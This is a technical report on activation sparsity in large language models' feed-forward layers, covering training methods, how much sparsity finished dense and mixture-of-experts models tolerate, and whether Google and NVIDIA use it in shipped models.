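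The sparse model is 18% faster than the dense SiLU model it would replace, but it is 0.9 points less accurate and its prediction error is 2.5% higher. A rough estimate suggests that a developer with these GPUs could have matched the sparse model's speed and accuracy by training a smaller dense model. Among the paper's dense ReLU models, accuracy rose by 1.8 points between 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. If SiLU models improve at a similar rate, one with about 1.25 billion parameters would match the sparse model's accuracy. Interpolation between the measured speeds suggests it would process about 145 tokens per millisecond, slightly more than the sparse model. The accuracy figures behind this estimate are noisy.

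A stronger penalty doesn't obviously help. Increasing it by half raised the speedup to 25.5%, but accuracy fell to 44.8%.

At the recommended strength, the penalty also caused over 30% of neurons to stop firing altogether, mostly early in training. Cetin and colleagues revived them by adding noise to their gate weights after every step, which raised accuracy to 46.6% but did not change the prediction error. They also trained a model without the penalty for 5,000 steps, then phased the penalty in over the next 5,000. This prevented dead neurons, but even with a much stronger penalty, the model ended up with 108 active neurons per layer and ran only 1.9% faster.

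### Meta: making a half-trained model sparse

Training a frontier model from scratch with an unproven activation function is very risky, so a developer would much prefer to add sparsity partway through training, starting from a checkpoint that already works. Lomeli and colleagues designed a method for this, called model casting, and tested it on models with 30 million to 5.8 billion parameters.

The method starts with an ordinary SiLU model trained on about 80 tokens per parameter. It then replaces SiLU with a function that gives the same output as SiLU for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. In the four-neuron example at the start of this report, neuron 1 would keep its value of 1.76 and the other three would become zero. ReLU would also have changed the 1.76 to 2, so the new function disturbs the trained model less. Training then continues for about 100 more tokens per parameter.

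The swap alone gives 69% sparsity in the model with 0.81 billion parameters. To increase sparsity further, Lomeli and colleagues add a self-adjusting L1 penalty. After each training step, the software multiplies the penalty's strength by 1.03 if sparsity is below the target and divides it by 1.03 if sparsity is above. A penalty that is too weak therefore doubles in about 24 steps, and the developer can set a sparsity target instead of guessing at a coefficient. When they added the penalty to a model that kept SiLU, it produced little sparsity and made the model worse.

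Their baseline is a SiLU model with the same total training, including the later phase:

| Model (0.81 billion parameters) | Rise in prediction error | Sparsity | Reduction in feed-forward operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap to ReLU | 0.65% | 76% | 2.0 times |
| Swap to the new function | 0.36% | 69% | 1.8 times |
| New function and penalty | 0.68% | 89% | 2.5 times |
| New function, penalty and low-cost gate | 0.93% | 89% | 5.8 times |

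The gate made from thin matrices uses little compute, but developers have to build it into the model from the start to get the full benefit. When Lomeli and colleagues retrofitted it to an existing model, the converted model had 21% fewer parameters, but its error rose by 2.2%.

In their own results, the dense baseline's error falls from 2.145 at 0.81 billion parameters to 1.781 at 5.79 billion, with the training data growing in proportion. At that rate, a 0.93% rise in error is equivalent to making a dense model about 9% smaller. For a single user, that is a very good trade for removing over 80% of the feed-forward operations, but it may not be in a busy service. The version with an ordinary gate raises error by as much as making the model about 7% smaller, and with 32 users it would save only about 2% of the feed-forward memory reads, so a slightly smaller dense model would do better wherever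 memory is the bottleneck.

With 32-bit numbers, the 5.8-billion-parameter model's feed-forward layers ran 2.06 times faster on a GPU with an ordinary gate and 3.31 times faster with the low-compute one. These speedups drop to 1.71 and 2.41 times in the 16-bit format that developers more often use for serving. Lomeli and colleagues timed the complete model only on a CPU, where the low-compute gate raised the speedup from 1.53 to 1.88 times. If feed-forward layers took 60% of decoding time on the GPU, the 16-bit results would make the complete model about 1.3 and 1.5 times faster. The gain in their software would probably be smaller, because they say overheads outside these layers take up more of the running time on a GPU.

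Frontier developers mostly build mixture-of-experts models, so the most relevant test for them is one that Lomeli and colleagues report mainly in an appendix. They trained a small model with eight experts, two of them active for each token. At 59% sparsity inside the experts, the error rose by 1.65%. At 89% it rose by 4.2%, which is much harder to accept than the 0.68% rise in the dense model. Perhaps experts tolerate sparsity less well because routing has already removed the parameters that a token needs least. Sparsity still did better than using one expert per token instead of two, which raised the error by 4.6%. But results from a model with eight experts are weak evidence about one with 256.

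### Whether larger models lose less

None of these models is close to frontier size, so it matters a lot whether the performance lost to sparsity shrinks as models grow. Most of the evidence indicates that it does. Lomeli and colleagues found that sparsity with the lightweight gate raised error by 0.93% at 0.81 billion parameters and by 0.65% at 5.79 billion. Repeated runs of their smaller baseline differed by about 0.1%, though, so some of that decrease could be chance.

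The broadest study, *Q-Sparse* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), tests a more demanding kind of sparsity by applying a top-k rule to every vector that enters a matrix multiplication, in the attention layers as well as the feed-forward ones. The computer can then skip part of the gate too, which removes the limit of a factor of 3. A top-k rule normally blocks the training signal to every entry it sets to zero, so *Q-Sparse* uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the gradient as if the rule weren't there.

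Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, then trained such models from scratch, now with squared ReLU, and varied model size, the amount of training data and sparsity. The gap between sparse and dense models narrowed as models grew and hardly depended on the amount of training data. It widened more than proportionally as sparsity increased.

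The result on training data is encouraging for adoption, because developers train frontier models on far more data than these experiments use. If the gap had grown with data, small experiments would have understated it. The result on sparsity is less encouraging for interpretability. If each increase in sparsity hurts performance more than the last, developers who only want efficiency have another reason to stop short of a sparse basis. Many of the zeros in these models are also missing entries in the vectors that pass between layers, rather than idle neurons.

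Researchers disagree about whether larger models are naturally sparser. Luo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsing Law*, found that model size has little effect on sparsity. They applied their findings to a 2.4-billion-parameter model, which reached 93.5% sparsity and ran 4.1 times faster than its dense version. But with the penalty held fixed, Cetin and colleagues saw the average number of active neurons fall from 39 to 24 between 0.5 and 2 billion parameters, and Lomeli and colleagues saw sparsity rise by about 10 percentage points between their 70-million- and 1.8-billion-parameter models.

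Training data may partly explain the disagreement. In both of those experiments, the larger models also trained on proportionally more tokens, and Luo and colleagues found that sparsity depends on the amount of training data. Whether model size or data is responsible makes little difference to a developer, since frontier models are larger and train on more data.

### Small models, short tests and few users

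The largest model in these three programmes has 5.8 billion parameters, while open models with 400 billion already exist. Extrapolating to models about 70 times larger would be risky even with a clean trend, and the clearest trends come from dense models. Nobody in these programmes trained a sparse mixture-of-experts model at more than one size, so we can't tell whether the 4.2% penalty shrinks as models grow.

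The quality tests are also weak evidence about long reasoning and work as agents, which are what developers now sell. Cetin et al. used seven multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. On one of them, CommonsenseQA, every model they trained scored between 18.6% and 22.3%, about what guessing among the five options would give, so that test can't reveal any damage from sparsity. You et al. used the Gemma-2 benchmarks, which are a better check, but on a model with only 2 billion parameters.

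Results from Lomeli and colleagues suggest that averages can hide larger losses on harder tasks. They converted a finished model, Qwen3-1.7B, to 90% sparsity and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training but kept SiLU. The sparse model averaged 47.8 over twelve short tasks, compared with 49.4 for the SiLU copy. On HumanEval+, a test of writing working programs, it scored 4.3 points below the copy's 23.8, a loss of nearly a fifth. On another coding test, it scored 3.8 points below the copy's 40.0. The extra training data had already cut the HumanEval+ score from 39.6 to 23.8, so a developer with better data might see a different result.

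They also fine-tuned their own 0.81-billion-parameter models to follow instructions. The dense model followed every instruction in 22.9% of prompts. The models with 90% sparsity did so in 21.1% with an ordinary gate and 19.2% with the lightweight one, even though their prediction errors before fine-tuning were within 1% of the dense model's. At 75% sparsity the scores were 22.0% and 23.3%, so most of the decline seems to come from raising sparsity to 90%. These are small differences between weak models, and some may be noise.

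None of the three groups tested reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens. Nor did they train a sparse model with reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach reasoning. A model that reasons at length builds on its own earlier output, so a small deficit per token could add up. Reinforcement learning might repair the deficit, or make the neurons less sparse.

These experiments did not time decoding for many users at once on data-centre GPUs, which is the case that matters most to a large provider. Google and Meta tested decoding with only one user. *Q-Sparse* includes a variant that drops activations in blocks to suit batches, but using blocks restricts which activations the model can keep. Sakana AI and NVIDIA processed thousands of tokens together, but these came from continuous texts, so the 20.5% speedup might not hold for a batch of unrelated conversations, whose activations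 overlap less.

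## Sparsity already present in finished models

A developer who doesn't want to train a sparse model can try skipping neurons in an existing one. Smooth activation functions produce almost no exact zeros, so engineers have to decide which small values to treat as zero and how much loss in performance to accept. Estimates of how much sparsity a finished model can tolerate range from 17% to 91%, depending on those choices and on the model.

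### Critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues rank a layer's values by absolute size and keep the largest until their sizes add up to at least a chosen share p of the layer's total. In the four-neuron example at the start of this report, the gated SiLU values are 1.76, −0.54, −0.43 and 0.24, and their sizes add up to 2.97. With p = 0.7, the rule keeps neurons 1 and 2, whose sizes add up to 2.30, and cuts the other two, so the sparsity is 50%. The rule would keep fewer neurons for a token with one dominant neuron.

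They then vary p and measure the model's average score on nine short tests, including science questions, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. The model's critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original score. The procedure needs no training, so they could apply it to 13 open models.

The result depends on which values the rule ranks. The gate is available early, before the computer has touched the other two matrices, but it's a poor guide. As *SGA-Sparse* (2026) points out, a neuron with a small gate value can still matter if the number it multiplies is large. In the example, neuron 3 has the smallest gate value (0.14), yet after multiplication by 3 it contributes more than neuron 4. The table gives critical sparsity for some of the models before instruction tuning:

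| Model | Ranking full neuron values | Ranking gate values | Cutting the inputs of all three matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59% | 29% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 40% | 59% |

The highest sparsity figures, those for neurons' full values, are the hardest to use. The computer has to multiply by both W1 and W3 to find a neuron's full value, so it can save work only on W2. For Gemma 3 27B, that makes the feed-forward layer at most 1.33 times faster, while the lower sparsity in the gate column allows a speedup of 1.55 times. A perfect predictor of the full values would allow 3.8 times, but it would need training and take time to run.

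The method in the last column drops small entries from the token's vector before W1 and W3, and neurons with small activations before W2. This saves work in all three matrices without a predictor, and Szatkowski and colleagues recommend it as the most practical method that needs no training. But most of the weights it skips correspond to dropped entries in the token's vector rather than to idle neurons. Szatkowski and colleagues estimate that activation sparsity gives a speedup of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times. Speculative decoding, in which a faster draft model proposes tokens for the large model to check, gives up to 4 times with no loss of quality.

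Critical sparsity grows with model size. In the Gemma family it rises by about 5 percentage points with each doubling of parameters, and Szatkowski and colleagues expect frontier models to be sparser still. The trend is less regular in other families. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model tolerates less sparsity than the 14-billion one, perhaps because its layers have different proportions. More training data could also counteract the trend. Luo and colleagues found that SiLU models become less sparse as they train on more data, while ReLU models become sparser, although their largest SiLU model had only 1.2 billion parameters.

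Instruction tuning usually raises sparsity, to 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 62% for Llama 3.1 8B. At 84%, about 3,400 of Gemma's 21,504 neurons per layer are still active for each token.

Critical sparsity also varies a lot between tests, so a cut-off that works on one kind of text may hurt performance on another. With a version of Qwen3-4B trained to reason at length, higher sparsity tended to produce longer answers, some of which ran past the length limit. Longer answers also offset the speedup from sparsity, so a model that runs 1.3 times faster saves no time if it writes 1.3 times as much.

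### Inside the experts of larger models

The models above are mostly dense and have at most 32 billion parameters. Park and colleagues tested eight mixture-of-experts models with 1 to 400 billion parameters. In each expert the router chose, they sorted the neurons by the output of the activation function and set the lowest to zero. The range given earlier runs from 26.5% sparsity for IBM's Granite 1B to 90.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. At these levels, the models kept 95% of their original average score on five multiple-choice tests. Qwen3.5 models with 35 and 122 billion parameters reached 84.5% and 87.4% sparsity.

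Size is probably not the only cause. Maverick's experts have 8,192 neurons each and Granite's have 512. The four largest models also have shared experts, which process every token, while three of the four smallest have none.

Neurons in shared experts affect accuracy much more than those in routed experts. When Park and colleagues silenced neurons only in the routed experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model kept its accuracy over a wider range of sparsity than the slightly larger GPT-OSS-20B. When they silenced neurons in the shared experts too, this advantage mostly disappeared. It hardly mattered which routed experts kept more neurons; favouring those the router ranked highest improved accuracy by at most 2 points.

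The overall sparsity reported for the Qwen models therefore combines sparse routed experts with a shared expert that has no sparsity. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, each token uses eight routed experts with 4,096 neurons in total, plus a shared expert that, judging by the reported percentages, has 512. At about 84% overall sparsity, roughly 250 of the routed neurons are active, along with all 512 shared ones, so the shared expert contains about two thirds of the active neurons.

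Some neurons may be idle for every token. Park and colleagues examined one expert in the first layer of this model, using text from Wikipedia. At 95% sparsity, 284 of its 512 neurons never passed the cut-off, while a few passed it more than eight times as often as the average neuron. If other experts are similar, and if those neurons are also idle on code and other languages, a developer could delete them, which would save both memory and time at any batch size.

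### From 2.5 times per layer to 1.2 times overall

Park and colleagues also built this kind of skipping into vLLM. Their code computes the full gate, compares each value with a preset threshold, lists the neurons that pass and fetches only their weights from the other two matrices. These are the results for one expert layer of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a batch of 128 tokens on an AMD MI355X, a data-centre GPU:

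| Target sparsity | Sparsity in routed experts | Average test score | Speed of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 70.9% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 64% | 68.2% | 0.92 |
| 70% | 81% | 67.6% | 1.12 |
| 80% | 89% | 67.7% | 1.42 |
| 85% | 94% | 67.5% | 1.55 |
| 87% | 98% | 65.7% | 1.80 |

At 60% sparsity, the sparse code was slower than the ordinary code and the model had lost 2.7 points. A developer who accepted at most a 1% loss would need a lower sparsity, so skipping neurons would not speed up the model on this hardware at this batch size.

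The gain was largest for batches of 16 to 128 tokens. In smaller batches, fixed overhead, such as computing the gate and starting each program on the GPU, takes up much of the time. In larger batches, dense computation is faster. Sparsity still helps at 128 tokens because each of the 256 experts receives only four of them on average.

The figure of 2.5 times comes from the most favourable combination tested, the first expert layer of the 122-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090. The RTX 4090 is a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the whole model needs about 244 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. On the two data-centre GPUs, the best single-layer results were 2.0 times (NVIDIA H200) and 1.8 times (MI355X).

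Complete inference was timed only for the 35-billion-parameter model, which ran at most 1.2 times faster because its expert layers take only about 45% of the running time. Attention, the other parts of the model and vLLM's scheduling take the rest. Even if the expert layers had run 2.5 times faster, the whole model would have run only 1.37 times faster.

The overall speedup on the H200 was 1.20 times with up to 16 simultaneous requests and 1.13 times with 512, for prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. On the MI355X, it was 1.09 times with up to 16 requests, and there was no speedup with 512. A busy provider with recent hardware would therefore gain little. All these timings use the 85% setting, which lowers the test score by about 5%.

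*Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids computing the full gate, again without training. It keeps a second copy of W1 and W3 in 4 bits, uses it to estimate every neuron's full value, and then computes only the highest-ranked neurons with the original weights. The estimates only need to put the neurons in roughly the right order. When the feed-forward layers did 70% less work, decoding for one user ran up to 1.99 times faster, but Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 76.1 to 68.6. The copy adds about 12% to memory use, and the method doesn't support large batches. *Activation Sparsity with Weight Approximation for Faster LLM Decoding on Offloaded Weights* (2026) addresses another niche, models whose weights don't all fit in GPU memory.

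Skipping work depending on the input can also leak information about users' text, as Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) show in *SparSEEty*.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Szatkowski and colleagues find that Llama 3.1 8B has a critical sparsity of 52% when they rank full neuron values, 39% when they cut the inputs of all three matrices, and 28% when they rank the gate. Park and colleagues also rank the gate but report up to 90.8%. These results are compatible because the two groups measured different things in different models.

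The allowed loss explains a good part of the gap. In the vLLM test, the Qwen model lost 3.8% of its score at 57% sparsity and only another 1% by 84%. The same model would therefore have a critical sparsity below 57% by the stricter standard and about 84% by the looser one. The looser standard allows a 5% loss, but guessing would score about a third on these five tests, so losing 5% of a score of 70.9 means losing nearly a tenth of the model's margin over guessing.

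Multiple-choice tests also miss some of the damage. Luo and colleagues cut neurons until their models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 10%. Scores fell by less than half a point on average on common-sense tests, but by 3.6 points on reading comprehension. Park and colleagues used mostly common-sense and science questions, while Szatkowski and colleagues included two tests that required the model to produce its own answer.

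Sparsity hurts performance more when models generate longer text. *Sirius* (2024) reports that 50% sparsity clearly reduced accuracy in mathematics and coding for every model tested. *Motivating Next-Gen Accelerators with Flexible (N:M) Activation Sparsity* (2025) reports that keeping 8 of every 16 values largely preserved multiple-choice scores but reduced instruction following by about 26%. Part of that loss may come from the rigid 8-of-16 pattern, but errors can also build up over hundreds of generated tokens. The models trained to be sparse showed a similar weakness in coding.

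Finally, the effect of cutting neurons differed between architectures. Liu and colleagues tested CATS, an earlier method that ranks neurons by the gate, on the dense Qwen3-8B. Cutting 60% of the neurons reduced the average score from 76.1 to 59.6, and cutting 90% reduced it to 27.6, close to guessing. Scores fell much less at similar levels in the Qwen mixture-of-experts models, perhaps because their shared experts remained whole.

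For a developer who will accept only a small loss in performance, 50% to 75% sparsity is a reasonable estimate for dense models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and probably less for reasoning or writing code. Very large mixture-of-experts models may well tolerate more, but nobody has shown that they can lose 90% of their active neurons and still do the long tasks customers pay for.

### What the skipped neurons were doing

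Skipped neurons may have been active even if test scores barely drop. Liu and colleagues found that neuron values in Qwen3-8B roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero with long tails. In an ideal Laplace distribution, the largest 30% of values hold 88% of the sum of squares. The other 70% hold 12% of it, and about a third of the sum of absolute values. If the neurons' contributions point in unrelated directions, leaving out that 70% changes the layer's output by about √0.12, or 35% of its length. Yet when Liu and colleagues cut 70% of the neurons, selecting them by their exact values, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most models, so the rest of the network evidently compensates for large errors.

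Some small values matter for grammar. SiLU turns every negative input into a small negative output, never below about −0.28. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) replaced these negative inputs with zero in about 1% of the neurons in each layer, choosing neurons whose inputs deviated most from a bell curve. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on grammar tests fell sharply, while the error rate on eight multiple-choice tests rose by only about 4 points. Those eight include all five of Park and colleagues' tests. A magnitude cut-off would remove many similar values, though not exactly the same ones, and the usual tests might not show the harm.

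So these models don't compute in a sparse basis. A list of the neurons above the cut-off leaves out part of what the layer did, and the omitted part is spread over thousands of neurons.

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost fully for its choice between singular and plural verbs. They studied only that choice, and held all other neurons at their average values rather than at zero. At its critical sparsity, the same model needs about 220,000 neurons across its 32 layers for each token. The two results are compatible because a single behaviour can depend on only a few of the neurons the model uses at once.

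A model served with a cut-off runs only on the neurons that pass it, and researchers could study that version. But Park and colleagues' software switches between sparse and dense computation depending on batch size. The same prompt might use around 760 neurons in a layer of the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model when few people are using the service, and all 4,608 when many are.

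## What developers have shipped since 2025

Google and NVIDIA have released models whose feed-forward layers produce exact zeros. Google designed sparsity into Gemma 3n in 2025 and appears to have dropped it from the next generation. Since at least 2024, NVIDIA has used an activation function that produces zeros, in models of up to 550 billion parameters, but apparently not to skip computation.

### Gemma 3n and Gemma 4

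Gemma 3n is a pair of small open models for phones and laptops, built on what Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* calls a "mobile-first architecture". Activation sparsity saves the most when a model serves one person at a time, as it does on a phone. In the smaller model's configuration, published with Google's Gemma library, the sparsity setting is 0.95 in the first ten of 30 layers and zero in the other 20. The larger model has the same setting in ten of its 35 layers, according to the Gemma documentation. In each of the smaller model's sparse layers, Google uses statistical top-k to keep about 410 of the 8,192 neurons active. In the other layers, all of the neurons can be active.

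Sparsity in a third of the layers doesn't save much computation. At 95% sparsity, a gated feed-forward layer needs 37% of its usual operations. Averaged over all 30 layers, feed-forward computation falls by 21%. If feed-forward layers take 60% of decoding time, the whole model runs at most 1.15 times faster. Google hasn't said why it made only the first ten layers sparse. Shrestha and colleagues found that the early layers of OPT-66B were the sparsest, so Google may have chosen the layers where sparsity reduced accuracy the least.

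Gemma 4 followed in 2026, again with two small models for devices. Of the new features in Gemma 3n, Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* page lists six:

- activation sparsity
- AltUp, which widens the token's vector but updates only part of it in each layer
- LAuReL, which adds a small trained path around each layer
- MatFormer, which nests a smaller model inside a larger one
- per-layer embeddings, which are lookup tables that give each layer extra information about the token
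- cache sharing, which lets several attention layers use the same key-value cache

The architecture section of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions only the last two. In MaxText, Google's open training library, the Gemma 4 code imports the general feed-forward and mixture-of-experts layers. Hugging Face's announcement of Gemma 4 says that the model leaves out "complex or inconclusive features", but gives AltUp, not activation sparsity, as its example. Google may have found that sparsity didn't help, or may have been simplifying a design that had become hard to support in other people's software. These explanations have different implications for adoption, and nothing Google has published shows which is right.

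According to the Gemma 4 report, Google trained the models to tolerate low-precision weights, which shrinks the smallest one from 4.6 gigabytes to 0.8. Its weights take 2 or 4 bits each, and its activations take 8. With the smaller weights, a phone reads less than a fifth as much data per token in every layer. Google also added a small draft network for speculative decoding and released a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.8 billion parameters per token.

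Drafting also makes sparsity a little less useful. When the main model checks four tokens at once, it processes a batch of four even for a single user. If the tokens activate neurons independently, a sparse Gemma 3n layer needs 19% of its neurons instead of 5%, and 46% of its weights instead of 37%. The real increase is probably smaller, because tokens from the same text tend to share neurons.

Gemma 3n is still the clearest case of a large developer deliberately adopting activation sparsity, and Gemma 4 is evidence that the gain wasn't decisive even on phones. But these are two small models from one company, so they are weak evidence about how much sparsity throughout a larger model would have helped.

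### NVIDIA's squared ReLU

NVIDIA's Nemotron models use squared ReLU. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) already specifies it for a dense model with 340 billion parameters. *Nemotron-H* (2025) and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) keep it but replace most of the attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses it in a mixture-of-experts model with 31.6 billion parameters. *Stage 0*, NVIDIA's training guide for Nemotron 3 Super, specifies it for a mixture-of-experts model with 120.6 billion parameters that uses 22 of 512 experts per token.

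The largest model in the family, Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active per token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) states that the model has the same architecture as Super, which implies squared ReLU. The parameter count supports this because it allows only two matrices per expert, and SwiGLU needs three. Each of Ultra's 512 experts takes a vector of 2,048 numbers and has 5,120 neurons, so with three matrices each, the experts in one layer would have 16.1 billion parameters. Thirty-five such layers would exceed the size of the whole model, and nearly half of Ultra's 108 layers are expert layers.

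Two groups have measured how many zeros squared ReLU produces in Nemotron-H 8B, a dense model. Over 256 batches of text, *BitSparse* (2026) found an average of 92.73% zeros in its feed-forward layers, and no batch fell below 91.76%. *LCT* (2026) found 93.23% on four passages of 1,024 tokens. NVIDIA's architecture descriptions mention no sparsity penalty or top-k rule, so the zeros seem to have appeared during ordinary training, as they did in T5. *BitSparse* also tracked a small squared-ReLU model during training and found that its sparsity quickly rose from about 50% at the start to 82%.

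Nemotron-H, a finished model from a major developer, therefore has about as many zeros as Lomeli and colleagues obtained by adding a penalty. It still has many active neurons, about 1,560 of the 21,504 in each feed-forward layer for a given token. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for Super or Ultra. If 7.3% of the neurons in Super's chosen experts are active, about 4,700 neurons per layer are active for each token, counting the shared expert.

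It isn't clear why NVIDIA chose squared ReLU. The Nemotron-H report gives no reason, but it cites So and colleagues, who found the function in an automated search for transformers that need less compute to train, so saving compute was probably the motive. The design also has no gate, which makes each layer simpler and leaves room for more neurons with the same number of parameters. *LatentMoE*, a paper by Elango, Bhatia and colleagues at NVIDIA discussed below, uses gated SwiGLU layers in a 16-billion-parameter test model copied from DeepSeek and ungated squared ReLU layers in NVIDIA's own designs with 73 and 95 billion parameters.

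NVIDIA's Ultra, which uses squared ReLU, scores about as well on agent and reasoning tests as GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two leading Chinese open models. The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show whether squared ReLU is better or worse than SwiGLU. But Ultra's scores weaken the argument that developers need smooth activation functions to compete.

### What NVIDIA does with the zeros

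NVIDIA's accounts of how it prepares Super for use describe number formats and drafting but don't mention skipping inactive neurons. NVIDIA offers two compressed versions, one in 8 bits for its Hopper chips and one mostly in 4 bits for the newer Blackwell chips. The 4-bit version stores and multiplies the routed experts' weights and activations in NVFP4, a format in which each block of 16 values shares a scale. More sensitive parts of the model stay in 8 or 16 bits.

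According to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the 4-bit version keeps a median of 99.8% of the original accuracy, and producing it took less than two hours on eight GPUs. On a test with 8,000 tokens of input and 64,000 of output, it generated 2.2 times as many tokens per second as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The 16-bit version generated only 0.6 times as many as GPT-OSS-120B, so the 4-bit version was more than three and a half times as fast as the 16-bit one. Skipping neurons inside the experts of a Qwen model made that model at most 1.2 times as fast and lowered its test score by about 5%.

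Skipping zeros in a Nemotron model would not reduce accuracy, because the zeros are exact. But these layers have no gate, so the computer can skip only part of one of their two matrices. At 92.7% sparsity, this makes a layer at most 1.86 times faster, and less when several tokens share the weights. Nemotron 3 Super also uses drafting. With seven-token drafts, each check yielded 3.45 tokens on average. Checking such a draft means running about eight tokens through the model together. In a dense layer with Nemotron-H's sparsity, if each token activated neurons independently, the eight tokens would together need 45% of the neurons, and the share of weight reads saved would fall from 46% to 27%.

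Low-precision formats also create some zeros. Before scaling, the largest value NVFP4 can represent is 6 and the smallest above zero is 0.5. When the largest value in a block is scaled to 6, anything smaller than about 1/24 of it rounds to zero. Storing activations this way therefore gives even a SwiGLU model some exact zeros. Ordinary dense multiplication doesn't skip them, so they add no savings beyond those of the smaller format.

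*Nemotron 3 Super* also reports that in some expert layers, the weights into and out of certain neurons shrank toward zero during training. By the end, about 7% of the model's parameters had gradients of exactly zero, so training no longer changed them. NVIDIA investigated this to check that training was healthy, and believes that 4-bit rounding made it happen sooner. The smaller Nano, trained in 16 bits, reached a similar state after about 10 trillion tokens. A developer could probably delete such neurons and save memory for every user, as with the neurons that never passed the cut-off in Park and colleagues' Qwen expert.

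Zero activations may be most useful in training. *BitSparse* and *LCT* both look for ways to compress the activations that a GPU stores during training. A steady level of sparsity helps, because the memory must fit the least sparse batch, and in Nemotron-H that batch's sparsity was only one percentage point below the average. If the memory savings are large enough, developers would have a reason to want sparsity regardless of how many users they serve. But compression becomes attractive at the sparsity Nemotron-H already has, so it gives developers little reason to increase sparsity until only a handful of neurons are active.

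### The costs NVIDIA chose to cut

NVIDIA designs both chips and models, so its engineers are unusually well placed to exploit zero activations if doing so is worthwhile. *LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains which bottlenecks they targeted instead. The paper analyses Qwen3-235B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token, running on 64 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs.

A GB200 can do 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations and read 8 terabytes from memory per second, so it has to do 1,250 operations for each byte it reads to avoid being idle. For an expert with the dimensions of Qwen3-235B's, reaching that ratio takes about 1,418 tokens per expert. Services that need to respond quickly have only a few hundred tokens per expert, so their speed is limited by how fast the chip can load weights.

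Skipping neurons would save almost none of that loading when each expert receives 200 tokens. At 93% sparsity, if the tokens choose independently, the chance that none of them needs a particular neuron is about one in two million, so the GPU would have to load nearly every neuron. Even at a modest load of 1,024 tokens per step, each of Super's experts receives 44 on average, and together those tokens would need 96% of the expert's neurons. Skipping would help only when a step contains no more than a few dozen tokens.

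When a service runs very large batches to serve as many users as possible, communication between GPUs becomes the main bottleneck. The experts are spread over many GPUs, so each token's vector has to be sent to the GPUs that hold its experts, and the results have to be sent back. Elango and colleagues calculate that for Qwen3-235B this communication takes about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. If the two happened one after the other, removing all of the arithmetic would shorten the step by only a tenth. Skipping neurons doesn't reduce the traffic, because an expert returns a vector of the same length whether ten of its neurons were active or a thousand.

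This calculation uses the chip's peak speed at 4 bits. On slower chips, or with more bits per number, arithmetic takes a larger share of the time, so skipping it saves more. Still, the trend toward lower precision works against sparsity, because each reduction shrinks arithmetic's share of the time.

Elango and colleagues propose compressing each token's vector before sending it to the experts. In Super, the vector shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, which cuts the weights and traffic per expert to a quarter. NVIDIA then uses about four times as many experts, which improves accuracy while keeping total weights and traffic about the same. Both Super and Ultra use this design.

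NVIDIA's engineers also considered making the experts narrower but rejected it because they expect quality to depend on the total number of neurons in the chosen experts. Their formula counts every neuron, including those that are zero for the token. They could accept that argument and still skip the zeros, since skipping them leaves the output unchanged. NVIDIA identified weight loading as a main bottleneck and had models full of zeros, yet it changed the dense parts of the design. This is fairly strong evidence that it didn't think skipping neurons would be worthwhile in large services.

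### Other leading open models

Routing among experts has become nearly universal at the top of the open-weight field. The Gemma 4 report lists leading open models by their scores on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers, as of June 2026. Every open model on the list is a mixture-of-experts except Google's own dense Gemma models. The table shows five models from other developers, along with Nemotron 3 Ultra:

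| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3% | SwiGLU |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3% | SwiGLU |
| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5% | SwiGLU |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10% | Squared ReLU |
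| Qwen 3.5 397B | Alibaba | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4% | SwiGLU |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 120 billion | 5 billion | 4% | SwiGLU |

For the four Chinese models, the last column gives the activation function of the earlier generations they build on (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3). The GPT-OSS model uses a slightly modified SwiGLU. Apart from NVIDIA, these developers have kept a smooth gate and reduce computation by running only some experts for each token. Kimi K2.6, for example, leaves out about 97% of its parameters for each token, far more than activation sparsity alone could.

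Four-bit weights are becoming common too. NVIDIA measured GPT-OSS-120B with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. When it compared Ultra with GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.5, it ran all four in NVFP4. Those are NVIDIA's test settings, and the companies that serve these models may use others. But they show that a developer who adopts activation sparsity now would usually be adding it to a model that already uses experts and low precision, so sparsity has to improve on that combination.

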